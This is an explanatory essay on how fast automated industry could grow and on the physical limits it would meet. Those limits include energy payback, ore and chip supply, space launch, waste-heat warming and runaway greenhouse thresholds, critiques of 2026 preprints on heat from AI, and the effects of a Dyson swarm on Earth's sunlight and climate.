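The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how industry could grow faster using methods that people use now or have used before. Builders could leave out whatever exists only for human workers, bring average plants up to the standard of the best, make cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long, and replace some machinery with labour, which now costs so little. With plants staffed around the clock, the first of these changes alone shortens the doubling time to about seven months.

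### Energy payback as a speed limit

Better technology could shorten the doubling time further, but an industry must still produce the energy it uses to grow. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. The number of such panels can't grow by more than 10% a day, even if energy is the only limit, so it takes at least a week to double.

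Binder calculates that today's solar power takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, which makes it the slowest part of an economy that runs on sunlight. Much of that energy goes into making panels last for 25 years. An industry that doubles every few weeks does not need panels to last that long, so he sketches one designed to last for one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, unrolled on the ground and held down with steel staples. The light-absorbing layers are half a micrometre thick.

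Making a square metre of this film would take about 4 megajoules. At 25% efficiency, it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night in a sunny place, so it would generate the energy used to make it in 28 hours. Including the energy needed to make cables, converters, a 1,000-kilometre power line and batteries for the night raises this to about ten days.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build, and the faster the industry grows, the less time each factory has had to earn that energy back. Binder combines the two costs in one equation:

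1 = gT + g²S

T is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. S measures the energy tied up in factories and is 154 when time is in days. Solving for g gives growth of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Processing materials and setting up factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with delays of up to 12 days at every step in the supply chain, it stays between about ten days and a month.

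Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy needed to extract iron or aluminium from ore, and the best plants already use only about twice that. If every process reached its minimum, the time the whole system takes to generate the energy used to build it would fall from ten days to about three. Further gains would have to come mainly from using less material.

Binder worked out the design with help from an AI model, and nobody has built it. Nobody has deployed the absorbing material, perovskite, at scale, and the battery depends on a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours rather than a year. Present reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 trillion watts, five times today's energy use, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might do without caesium. The calculation covers only energy. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains,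 and Binder thinks they might set a tighter limit that is harder to work out from basic physics.

### The fastest organisms

Some living things copy themselves far faster than any of these systems. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* gives doubling times of 20 minutes for the gut bacterium *E. coli* and ten minutes for *Vibrio natriegens*. Present human energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's total output. At ten minutes each, 44 doublings would take less than eight hours, but bacteria run out of food long before that.

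Algae are a better comparison for an industry, since they live on sunlight. The fastest-growing algae double every couple of hours. But they can't generate electricity, carry power over long distances or hold up a large structure, so Binder doesn't think anything like them could run an economy. He doesn't rule out a doubling time of several days for very small machines that use energy where they collect it.

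Larger replicators tend to copy themselves more slowly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* proposes that copying time rises with the fourth root of mass, so a machine 10,000 times heavier takes ten times as long. By that rule, replicators a metre or more across would need months or years unless they used nanotechnology. The rule fits industrial designs only loosely. The seed of Freitas's starship is about four times as heavy as NASA's lunar factory, so it should take about 1.5 times as long to copy itself, but the two copying times differ by a factor of more than 50. Both times were also targets that the designers chose. The rule therefore describes organisms reasonably well but is weak evidence about factories.

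### Construction time, ore and chips

Delays in putting new capital to use greatly slow an economy that grows this fast. In the toy economy, if each new machine took a year to install, growth would fall from 70% to 42% a year. Binder also finds that delays slow growth, but with waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the US economy would still double in about 1.5 years if plants were staffed around the clock. He considers much shorter waits realistic, since Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

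Ore is a smaller problem at first. As miners use up the best deposits, they have to dig more rock for each tonne of metal. Average copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that mining copper and similar metals would take two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings. That would barely slow growth, because mining is a small part of the economy and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

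Oil is scarcer, and building four times today's capital would use up most of what is left. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries at costs projected for 2030 would double in about 1.5 years instead of 0.9.

These estimates stop at an economy ten times the present size, a little over three doublings away. At that size, the average new copper ore would hold around 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An industry that used as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun would be 13 doublings away, and Binder's mining data provide almost no information about most of that range. Heat would also become a problem on the ground over the same range.

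Chips could slow growth much earlier. Making the most advanced ones takes some of the most complicated machines in the world, and critics doubt that money alone could double the number of these machines every year. Binder replies that chips make up only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions. But his tables average over whole industries, so they can't show whether a single supplier of one machine could keep up. He concedes that they could hide a bottleneck within a broader industry and that he has not studied the matter in detail.

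### Tasks that stay human, laws and past growth

Economists have a more general reason to expect slower growth. When a product needs many steps, the slowest step limits output, however fast the others become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such steps weak links and argue that they would restrain explosive growth. Their evidence comes from past automation in the United States, where machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers.

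Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. That assumes people can retrain quickly and that the remaining task takes an average share of the work. He also points out that his calculation concerns physical goods, so hairdressing and childcare could stay as slow as they are now without slowing the production of steel or solar panels. This second reply works well for expansion into space, where the amount of material and power matters more than gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of goods and services.

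Governments could also forbid such growth. Binder expects laws to slow it but not stop it everywhere, since any country that went ahead would gain a great deal. Slow adoption of the technology would likewise delay the boom without changing its speed once it began.

No large economy has ever doubled in a year. Supporters of fast growth cite slower precedents. A contributor to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points to double-digit growth in China, South Korea and other East Asian countries as they caught up with richer ones. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in about seven years. *Explosive growth from substitution* offers a closer parallel to Binder's argument, drawing on a 2025 model of British history by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. In that model, growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution largely because production came to depend less on land, which people can't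 manufacture, just as they can't yet manufacture workers. The parallel makes another acceleration plausible, but Britain's economy never came close to doubling in a year, so the input-output tables are the only evidence for the size of the jump.

A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, complained that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder largely accepts this. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics, and that they may be right. The objection is somewhat weaker for an expansion-maximizing schedule, because whoever followed one would reinvest everything they could, as the von Neumann growth rate assumes. They would still need robots that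 can do all the work in a mine, a steelworks and a chip factory, which don't yet exist.

### From Earth's industry to space

Binder's doubling times are close to the pace that Armstrong and Sandberg need at Mercury, but his data describe industry on Earth. Factories here have air, water, coal, rich ores and cheap transport, and they shed heat into rivers and the atmosphere. No comparable data exist for industry in a vacuum. His results therefore support the idea that heavy industry can grow very fast without workers, but they don't show how fast it could grow on the Moon or Mercury.

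Data centres may be among the first large industrial sites in space, and SpaceX and Google have both announced plans to put some in orbit. Sunlight there can be nearly constant, but everything has to be launched by rocket. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 10,000 tonnes of solar arrays if they delivered 0.1 kilowatts per kilogram, like those on today's spacecraft. At the $14,000 per kilogram that Borgue and Hein assumed in 2020, launching the arrays alone would cost $140 billion. At a hundredth of that price, it would cost $1.4 billion.

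Cooling also takes up a lot of room. At 300 K, a flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds at most about 920 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt needs more than a square kilometre of radiators. Running them at 350 K would nearly halve the area, but the chips would have to tolerate the heat. These constraints don't rule out a data centre in orbit, but building one would do little by itself to start a self-growing industry there, since every chip and panel would come from Earth.

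The world's rockets now lift a few thousand tonnes a year into orbit. Landing NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed with chemical rockets would take roughly 500 to 1,000 tonnes in low orbit, most of it fuel. Existing rockets could therefore launch enough mass in a year to land several seeds, though no one has built one yet.

Supplying the factories afterwards would be harder. Suppose that launching 3,000 tonnes a year to low orbit delivers 300 to 600 tonnes of cargo to the Moon, and that the lunar factories import 5% of each new factory's mass. The cargo would then support 6,000 to 12,000 tonnes of new factories a year. If one seed doubled annually, imports would start to limit growth after six or seven doublings, when the factories totalled about 6,400 to 12,800 tonnes. The number of rockets could grow with the rest of an automated economy on Earth, which would raise that limit. SpaceX designed its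 Starship rocket to carry 100 tonnes or more to low orbit and to fly repeatedly, so a thousand flights a year would lift about 100,000 tonnes, enough for about five more doublings under the same assumptions.

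## Waste heat on Earth

Until an industry can supply itself in space, most of its growth has to happen on Earth, where it adds to the 0.04 W of waste heat per square metre that people already release. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air have a warming effect of about 2.7 W per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025). Waste heat threatens the whole planet only if energy use grows several hundredfold. An industry that doubles every year would grow that much in about nine years.

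### Forecasts since the 1960s

In a 1969 paper that Balbi and Lingam quote, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote that at the growth rate of the time, the heat people produce would be comparable with the energy from the Sun in "less than two hundred years". That timescale requires growth of about 5% a year, which was normal in the 1960s. Energy use has since grown at about 2% a year, and at that rate the same increase would take about 500 years.

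The radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner expected trouble much sooner. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), he argued that settling other stars could not solve the problem of population growth, even with perfect technology. According to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018), he extrapolated the trends of his day and got "doomsday" years between 2020 and 2050, when people would run out of space or food or overheat the planet directly. Today's waste heat is far below that level, warming the Earth by roughly a hundredth of a degree.

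In 2008, Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Tufts University, calculated that waste heat would warm the Earth over the next 250 years even if greenhouse gases stopped rising, as Venkataraman (2009) reported in *It's Not Just Greenhouse Gases, But Waste Heat as Well*. Balbi and Lingam put his longer projection at about 10 K of warming over 350 years, which requires energy use to grow by about 1.9% a year. According to *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008), on the blog In It for the Gold, if everyone used as much power as Americans did, the total would be only about a third of a watt per square metre. To warm the planet by 10 K, the same population would have to use about 100 times that much per person. It is hard to see what people would do with so much energy, but an industry of self-copying machines can grow without more people.

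These were all calculations on paper, but Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) added the heat to a climate simulation in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*. They distributed each country's energy use according to where its people live and released the heat into the lowest layer of the model's atmosphere. In 2005 the heat averaged 0.028 W per square metre globally, 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. According to *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from the US research consortium UCAR, these regional values reach up to 40% of carbon dioxide's local effect.

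In the simulation, waste heat at its 2005 level and at the level projected for 2040 caused no significant continental-scale warming. For 2100, the simulation used an assumed 0.19 W per square metre worldwide, which corresponds to growth of about 2% a year. At that level, the most industrialized continents warmed by 0.4 to 0.9 °C.

### A formula for the warming

Balbi and Lingam derive a simple formula for much larger amounts of heat. It starts from the energy balance at the planet's surface, with everything in watts per square metre:

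S(1 − A)/4 + ½εσT⁴ + Q = σT⁴

The first term is absorbed sunlight, where S is the sunlight falling on a square metre that faces the Sun (1,361 W) and A is the share the planet reflects (0.3). The second term is the greenhouse effect. The atmosphere absorbs a fraction ε of the heat that the ground radiates and sends half of it back down. Q is the waste heat. The right side is the heat that the ground radiates at temperature T, given by the Stefan-Boltzmann law.

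Collecting the T⁴ terms and writing τ for 1 − ε/2 gives

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Without waste heat, the temperature has some value T₀, so that S(1 − A)/4 = τσT₀⁴. Dividing the two equations removes both τ and σ:

ΔT/T₀ = [1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A))]^(1/4) − 1

The warming, ΔT, therefore depends only on the ratio of waste heat to absorbed sunlight, which is 238 W per square metre. At Earth's average surface temperature of 288 K, the first watt per square metre of waste heat adds about 0.3 K. The derivation assumes that τ stays constant as the planet warms, meaning that the atmosphere does not trap a larger share of the outgoing heat than it does now.

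Balbi and Lingam check the formula against Flanner's simulation. For industrial regions in 2100, they use 1.2 W per square metre, which gives a warming of 0.36 K. They report 0.44 to 0.54 K from the simulation and call this good agreement. However, 1.2 W per square metre is a regional figure, and the formula describes a whole planet. The formula ignores winds, which carry heat away from a warm region. It also ignores changes in water vapour and clouds, which the simulation includes and which can add to the warming. Omitting winds raises the formula's estimate, while omitting water vapour and clouds can lower it, so the match may be partly luck. With the worldwide figure of 0.19 W per square metre, the formula gives an average warming of only 0.06 K.

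### How much heat is too much

Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. The lower is 6 K, which in one set of ecological models was enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide when the warming was rapid. They also cite studies in which warming above 10 K causes heat stress across many species, and warming of 12 K makes large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals.

The upper threshold is a surface temperature of about 330 K, or 57 °C. Around that point, climate models enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which large amounts of water vapour reach the upper atmosphere. Sunlight splits the vapour there, and the hydrogen escapes into space. Losing an ocean this way would take hundreds of millions of years or more, so the heat would kill people long before the water was gone.

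By the formula, a warming of 10 K takes just under 35 W of waste heat per square metre, about 870 times the present 0.04 W, or nearly ten doublings. The table shows how long reaching that level would take from today at three growth rates. Data centres have recently grown at about 15% a year, and one doubling a year is close to the pace that Binder's industrial tables allow.

| Warming in the simple formula | Waste heat per square metre | Multiple of today's | Years at 1% | Years at 15% | Years at one doubling a year |
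|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 20 W | 510 | 630 | 45 | 9 |
| 10 K | 35 W | 870 | 680 | 48 | 10 |
| 42 K (surface at 330 K) | 172 W | 4,300 | 840 | 60 | 12 |

The growth rate matters far more than the choice of threshold. At one doubling a year, the last threshold comes only three years after the first.

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. They start from energy use in the year 1800, and their formula then gives about 960 years to reach the lower threshold and 1,190 to reach the upper one.

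Balbi and Lingam also estimate the longest time any growing civilization could have before its waste heat makes its planet uninhabitable. They start with a planet at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone, the region where liquid water can exist on the surface, and add heat until conditions match those at the hot inner edge. They again get less than 1,000 years, but this result seems to contain a unit error. Around the Sun, the difference in sunlight between the two edges is about two thirds of what Earth receives, or some 900 W per square metre. Their formula gives the maximum power they report, about 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ W, only if that difference is entered as 0.67 W per square metre instead of 900. With the correct unit, the result is about 1,350 years. The dates in the table don't depend on this calculation.

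### New heat and redirected heat

So far, each joule used from coal, oil, gas, uranium or fusion fuel has added a joule of heat to the planet, because that energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Wind turbines and dams add no extra heat, because they use energy that sunlight has already delivered and that would have turned into heat anyway.

Solar panels on the ground lie in between. A panel is usually darker than what it covers, so the planet absorbs some sunlight that it used to reflect. If panels that reflect a share Aₛ of the light absorb a power P, Balbi and Lingam find that the extra heat is

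Qₛ = P(A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

For perfectly black panels on a planet that reflects 30% of its light, this is 0.3P. But P is the light absorbed, not the electricity delivered, and present panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity. Allowing for such losses changes the comparison:

| Source | Heat added to Earth per joule of electricity |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power station, 33% efficient | 3 J |
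| Black solar panels, 20% efficient, on ground that reflects 30% | 1.5 J |
| Power beamed from space to a receiver 85% efficient | 1.2 J |
| Solar panels as reflective as the ground they cover | 0 |
| Wind and hydroelectric power | 0 |

Power from space adds heat to the Earth because it brings in energy that would have missed the planet. It still adds less heat than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, because most of the conversion losses stay in orbit. Solar panels on dark ground or open water would add very little heat.

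Ground solar can't grow forever, though. Covering the whole planet with black panels would make it absorb an extra 102 W per square metre and warm it by 27 K in the simple formula. *Five Billion Years of Solitude* (2013), on Centauri Dreams, describes energy use growing at 2.3% a year until it exceeds all the sunlight reaching the Earth in 2412. Fusion could then sustain the growth for some centuries, until its waste heat evaporated the oceans. But black panels would probably endanger the oceans before the switch to fusion.

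### Water vapour and the runaway greenhouse

The main reason for this is water vapour, which the simple formula leaves out. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree it warms, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so a warmer atmosphere traps a larger share of the heat. In the formula, the Earth radiates an extra 3.3 W per square metre for each degree of warming. When climate scientists include water vapour, clouds and melting ice, their central estimate is only about 1.2 W.

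Warming of 10 K then requires about 12 W per square metre instead of 35. That is about 300 times today's waste heat, or a little over eight doublings. The time needed to reach it falls from 680 years to about 570 at 1% growth, and from 48 years to 41 at 15%. The climate's response probably also strengthens as the planet gets hotter, which would shorten these times slightly further.

At higher temperatures, the same feedback limits how much heat the planet can lose. Infrared radiation escapes to space from the height above which there is too little water vapour to absorb most of it. In saturated air, the amount of vapour depends only on temperature, so the air at this height is always at about the same temperature. If the surface warms, the radiating layer moves up but gets no hotter, and the outgoing radiation stops rising. For a cloudless, saturated atmosphere, the maximum is about 280 to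 290 W per square metre. A planet that takes in more than this keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated, a process called a runaway greenhouse.

The Earth absorbs about 240 W per square metre from the Sun, so another 40 to 50 W per square metre of waste heat would reach the limit. That is 1,000 to 1,250 times today's level, or about ten doublings. By coincidence, this amount is only slightly more than the heat that gives 10 K of warming in the simple formula. The formula's higher temperatures are therefore misleading for a wet planet. At 330 K, the formula has the Earth radiating about 410 W per square metre, more than a saturated atmosphere can emit.

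Nobody knows the exact limit for the real Earth. Dry subtropical air lets more heat escape, and thicker clouds could reflect more sunlight, so estimates of the margin differ between models. But even if the margin were twice as large, an industry that doubled every year would use up the difference in one more year.

### How long the oceans delay the warming

All these temperatures apply once the planet has reached its new balance. At first, the oceans absorb most of the heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the planet's effective heat capacity as 4.76 × 10²³ J per degree, which mostly reflects the upper ocean. At that value, 35 W per square metre warms the surface by about 1.2 K in the first year. Warming then slows as the surface radiates more, and reaches about two thirds of the eventual 10 K after nine years. The deep ocean takes centuries to warm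 fully.

This delay makes almost no difference if industry grows by 1% a year. If it doubles every year, the temperature lags well behind equilibrium, but the heat grows so fast that 10 K of warming arrives only one to three years later than the formula predicts. Land would warm sooner than the sea, especially around the factories.

Evaporating the oceans takes longer. Heating their roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water to 100 °C takes about 5 × 10²⁶ J, and turning it into steam takes another 3.1 × 10²⁷ J, for a total of about 3.6 × 10²⁷ J. As steam built up, its pressure would raise the boiling point, which would change the total by perhaps a quarter.

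| Power heating the water | Time to evaporate the oceans |
|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W, equal to absorbed sunlight | about 950 years |
| 10¹⁸ W | about 110 years |
| 10¹⁹ W | about 11 years |
| 10²⁰ W | about 14 months |

These times assume that all the waste heat goes into the water. If industry released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would take in 480 W per square metre in total and could radiate up to about 290 W per square metre, so boiling the water away would take roughly 1,200 years instead of 950. At 10²⁰ W, the heat radiated to space would barely change the time.

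A power of 10²⁰ W is about five million times present energy use, or 22 doublings. If industry on the ground doubled its energy use every year from today's level, it would pass the runaway limit after about ten years and would have released enough heat to evaporate the oceans after about 22. For most of the 12 years in between, the oceans would remain, but the surface would be far too hot for people.

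Unlike the warming effect of carbon dioxide, waste heat stops as soon as the machines do. If the machines shut down early enough, the surface would cool over years to decades. Cooling is less certain after a long runaway greenhouse, because a thick steam atmosphere might absorb enough sunlight to stay hot without the waste heat.

### Claims about heat from AI

Three preprints from 2026 connect these limits to artificial intelligence. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts AI's share of world electricity in 2024 at 1.5%, though it bases AI's growth on a chart that covers data centres in general. World electricity use averages about 3.5 trillion watts, so AI uses about 50 billion watts, or 0.0001 W per square metre of the Earth's surface. This is roughly a quarter of 1% of all human waste heat, though counting losses at power stations might double or triple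 AI's contribution. In the simple formula, 0.0001 W per square metre warms the Earth by 0.00003 K.

Nachtrieb works at MIT and Smith at the rocket company Blue Origin. They define a "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water, and calculate the time to reach it as

t = k/r

Here r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use can still grow before reaching the limit. They find k = 10, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. At 15% growth per year, the limit is 67 years away.

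The equation is sound, but Nachtrieb and Smith get 67 years by applying AI's 15% annual growth rate to the world's entire energy use of 633 exajoules a year, nearly all of which goes to uses other than AI. If only AI grows that fast, starting from its actual 0.0001 W per square metre, its heat takes about 100 years to bring the surface to boiling point. Even that requires 15% growth for a century, which multiplies AI's energy use by about four million. The paper lists several things that could slow AI's growth much earlier, including energy prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data.

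The value k = 10 also leaves out the greenhouse effect, since it implies a starting temperature of about 255 K. Using the real 288 K shortens the time from 67 years to 62. Choosing 373 K as the final temperature overstates the time by more. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, notes that the Earth would be uninhabitable for humans long before its surface got that hot. With all energy growing at 15%, the runaway limit would be about 50 years away. The date is therefore too early for AI alone, but too late if the entire energy supply grew at this rate.

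In a simulation in the same paper, fusion power grows until it has used up the deuterium in the oceans around 2200, a century after the Kelvin limit. The simulation does not include climate. By the paper's estimate of the fuel, burning all of it would release about 4,400 times the heat needed to evaporate the oceans.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), the first of two preprints by Zhu and Zhu, argues more generally that heat, rather than data or money, will be the main obstacle to AI's growth in the coming decades. It defines a maximum rate at which the Earth can shed heat before its ecosystems collapse but gives no value for that rate, so no calculation supports the claim about decades. At 15% annual growth, AI alone would take about 85 years to reach a limit of 35 W per square metre. Zhu and Zhu also think AI could reduce total heat by making the rest of the economy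 less wasteful, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships, but they warn that people might use the savings for more computing.

In the second preprint, Zhu and Zhu claim that heat will breach a critical ecological threshold in less than 6.5 years. They set the threshold at 1.5 °C of warming since pre-industrial times and say that 0.3 °C remains. Multiplying 0.3 °C by the heat capacity of 4.76 × 10²³ J per degree gives a "safety buffer" of 1.42 × 10²³ J. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 W per square metre more than it radiates, which adds 2.19 × 10²² J a year. Dividing the buffer by this rate gives 6.5 years.

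The 1.36 W is the planet's energy imbalance, caused mainly by greenhouse gases. Zhu and Zhu call it "un-emitted waste heat", but they also say that carbon emissions drive it and that AI's heat is currently a minor factor. Human waste heat equals about 3% of the imbalance, and AI's heat equals less than 0.01%, so the countdown would be the same without data centres. The countdown also implies warming of almost half a degree per decade, well above the rate of recent decades.

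In the worst scenario considered, heat from AI shortens the countdown to four or five years. That would require AI to release an average of 2 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁴ W over the whole period, which is 11 to 23 times the power people use today and at least 4,000 times what AI uses now.

### Ways around the limit

Better efficiency only postpones the problem if energy use keeps growing. Making everything ten times more efficient would delay it by 230 years at 1% annual growth, 16 years at 15%, and a little over three years if energy use doubled every year.

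Builders could also reduce the sunlight reaching the planet. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air, sunshades in space, and moving the Earth into a wider orbit. To offset 35 W of waste heat per square metre, a sunshade would have to block about 15% of the sunlight, which would also leave less light for plants and solar panels. Blocking all sunlight would offset only 238 W per square metre, and an industry doubling every year would reach that level less than three years after passing 35 W. Moving the Earth to get the same 15% reduction would require an orbit about 8% wider and take at least 2 × 10³² J, or six days of the Sun's entire output.

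Another option is to radiate heat at wavelengths between about 8 and 13 micrometres, where dry, clear air is fairly transparent. A surface at 400 K (127 °C) that emits only in this band could send up to about 490 W per square metre to space, some 370 W more than ordinary ground. Shedding an extra 35 W per square metre averaged over the planet would take about 48 million square kilometres of radiators, a third of all land. Clouds block this band, so the real area would be larger. Water vapour also blocks more of this band as the air gets wetter, so radiators would work best on high, dry ground. Computer chips run well below 127 °C, and pumping their heat up to that temperature would take more energy and produce more heat.

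Moving industry off Earth is the only option without a fixed ceiling. Balbi and Lingam suggest putting energy-hungry work in open space or on lifeless worlds. An article in The Space Review similarly argues that settling space would solve the next global heat problem after carbon dioxide. Factories and data centres in orbit can send down goods or information with almost no heat, but all the energy that power satellites deliver to industry on the ground heats the Earth.

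Launching a data centre into orbit also releases heat. In their first preprint, Zhu and Zhu say that an orbital data centre must run long enough to save the Earth more heat than its launch produced. A rocket the size of Starship burns very roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, which releases about 500 megajoules per kilogram of cargo. Solar arrays that deliver 0.1 kilowatts per kilogram produce that much energy in about two months. A data centre also needs chips, radiators and structure, so it might deliver only a tenth as much power per kilogram, in which case it would offset the heat of its launch in less than two years.

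## What a Dyson swarm does to Earth's sunlight and temperature

Moving industry into space keeps its heat out of Earth's air, but a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would block the planet's sunlight. Earth would certainly go dark, and it might also freeze, depending on where the swarm sends its heat.

A Dyson swarm has to release the energy it collects, because the Sun delivers far more than any structure could store. If a swarm with half of Mercury's mass stored all of it, within about six days it would hold enough energy to escape the Sun's gravity. Wright treats chemical and gravitational storage as negligible for this reason.

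### Sunlight turned into infrared

At Mercury's distance, each square metre of collector absorbs about 9,000 W. Suppose that the swarm uses all of this power itself, so that all of it becomes heat. In a sparse swarm, a flat collector can radiate freely from both faces, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives

2σT⁴ = 9,000 W/m², so T ≈ 530 K

In a complete swarm, heat from the inner faces can't escape. About one part in 7,000 hits the Sun, and the rest lands on other collectors. The outer faces must then shed everything:

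σT⁴ = 9,000 W/m², so T ≈ 630 K

A real swarm would fall between these values. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) applies the same balance to other stars and finds that a sphere's temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its radius, so a sphere four times as wide has half the absolute temperature.

Dyson pointed out in 1960 that a swarm would radiate as much total power as the star it encloses, whatever the swarm's temperature. Earth would still receive 1,361 W on each square metre facing the swarm, but the peak wavelength would shift from about 0.5 micrometres, in the visible range, to about 4.6 micrometres, in the infrared.

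From the ground, the swarm would be a black disc about 45 degrees across, about 85 times as wide as the Sun looks today. Objects cooler than about 800 K don't glow visibly, and less than a ten-billionth of the radiation from a surface at 630 K is visible light. A person standing in the open at noon would still feel heat radiating from the dark disc.

### Plants, clouds and air under a dark Sun

Plants use light with wavelengths between about 0.4 and 0.7 micrometres. A photon at 4.6 micrometres carries about a seventh of the energy of a red one, which is too little to drive the chemistry of chlorophyll, and adding more such photons wouldn't help. Crops would stop growing, and world grain stocks cover only a few months of consumption. Oxygen would last much longer, since burning all the carbon in living things and soils would use up only about 1% of the oxygen in the air.

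The effect on temperature is harder to work out because clouds, snow and ice reflect much of the visible light that reaches them but absorb most infrared. If Earth reflected 5% of the incoming power instead of 30%, it would absorb 323 W per square metre of its surface instead of 238. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, this increase would warm the surface by about 23 K. The absorbed power would also exceed the 280 to 290 W per square metre that a saturated atmosphere can radiate, which suggests a runaway greenhouse.

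Both results assume that the heat reaches the ground or the lower air, as most of it does today. Only about 40% of the swarm's radiation would fall at wavelengths where clear, dry air is fairly transparent, and clouds would block much of that. Water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb the rest, much of it high in the atmosphere, and that heat could return to space without warming the ground. If the air and the ground ended up at about the same temperature, that temperature would be around 2 °C, compared with today's surface average of about 15 °C.

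So the surface could become much hotter or more than ten degrees colder, and only a climate simulation with this unusual light source could narrow the range. Either way, there would probably be less rain. Sunlight heats the ground, which makes air rise and form rain clouds, and heating from above would suppress the rising air.

A much smaller, hotter swarm would leave Earth some visible light. In *On the possibility of the Dyson spheres observable beyond the infrared spectrum*, Osmanov and Berezhiani (2018) considered spheres with surface temperatures of 2,000 to 4,000 K, which would emit part of their radiation as visible light. The spheres would be made of graphene, a form of carbon that they expect to melt at around 4,500 K. By the balance used above, a complete swarm at 3,000 K would lie about 2.6 million km from the Sun's centre and shine like an old-fashioned light bulb. About 8% of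 its power would be visible, compared with nearly 40% for the Sun. Earth would therefore keep about a fifth of its present visible light, enough for many plants to grow. But Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors, built from Mercury's iron, would melt well below 3,000 K.

### Heat sent elsewhere

A swarm's builders could direct its heat away from Earth. A flat radiator emits most strongly straight ahead and nothing along its own plane, so turning the radiators edge-on to Earth would send the heat above and below the plane of the planets' orbits. The builders could also export power, for example by launching probes. If Armstrong and Sandberg's launcher used a full swarm's entire output, a sixth of the sunlight would leave as the probes' kinetic energy and the rest would become heat.

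In principle, a swarm could export far more. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* calculates the temperature of an ideal sphere that sends away as much work as the second law allows:

T = T☉ (R☉/R)^(2/3)

Here T☉ is the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,770 K, and R☉ and R are the radii of the Sun and the sphere. At Mercury's distance, this gives about 300 K, and only 5% of the sunlight ends up as heat. Earth would then receive about 18 W per square metre of surface, enough to keep it at roughly 130 K, or −140 °C. An efficient swarm that exports its power would therefore leave Earth colder than an inefficient one.

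### Swarms beyond Earth's orbit

If the swarm lies outside Earth's orbit, Earth keeps its sunlight but also receives infrared from the collectors' inner faces. This comes from every direction, so it heats the night side as well as the day side. For a complete sphere R times as far from the Sun as Earth is, the infrared falling on each square metre of Earth's surface is

Q = 1,361/R² W

Ordinary sunlight averages 340 W over the same surface. A perfectly black Earth without a greenhouse effect has a temperature of 278 K, so its warming would be

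ΔT = 278 × [(1 + 4/R²)^(1/4) − 1]

An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

| Distance of a complete sphere | Infrared per square metre of Earth | Warming of a black Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AU, just outside Earth's orbit | 1,361 W | 138 K |
| 2.13 AU, near the inner asteroid belt | 300 W | 48 K |
| 5.2 AU, Jupiter's orbit | 50 W | 10 K |
| 9.5 AU, Saturn's orbit | 15 W | 3 K |
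| 19.2 AU, Uranus's orbit | 4 W | 0.8 K |

About 40 to 50 W per square metre of additional heat would set off a runaway greenhouse on the real Earth. A complete sphere would have to be at Jupiter's distance from the Sun or farther to add less than that.

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) analyses this problem for a swarm made of solar cells. Ian Marius Peters, a solar-energy researcher at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany, told pv magazine that he began the study out of curiosity. He also meant it as a commentary on climate change, because a Dyson sphere is a large energy project with unintended consequences.

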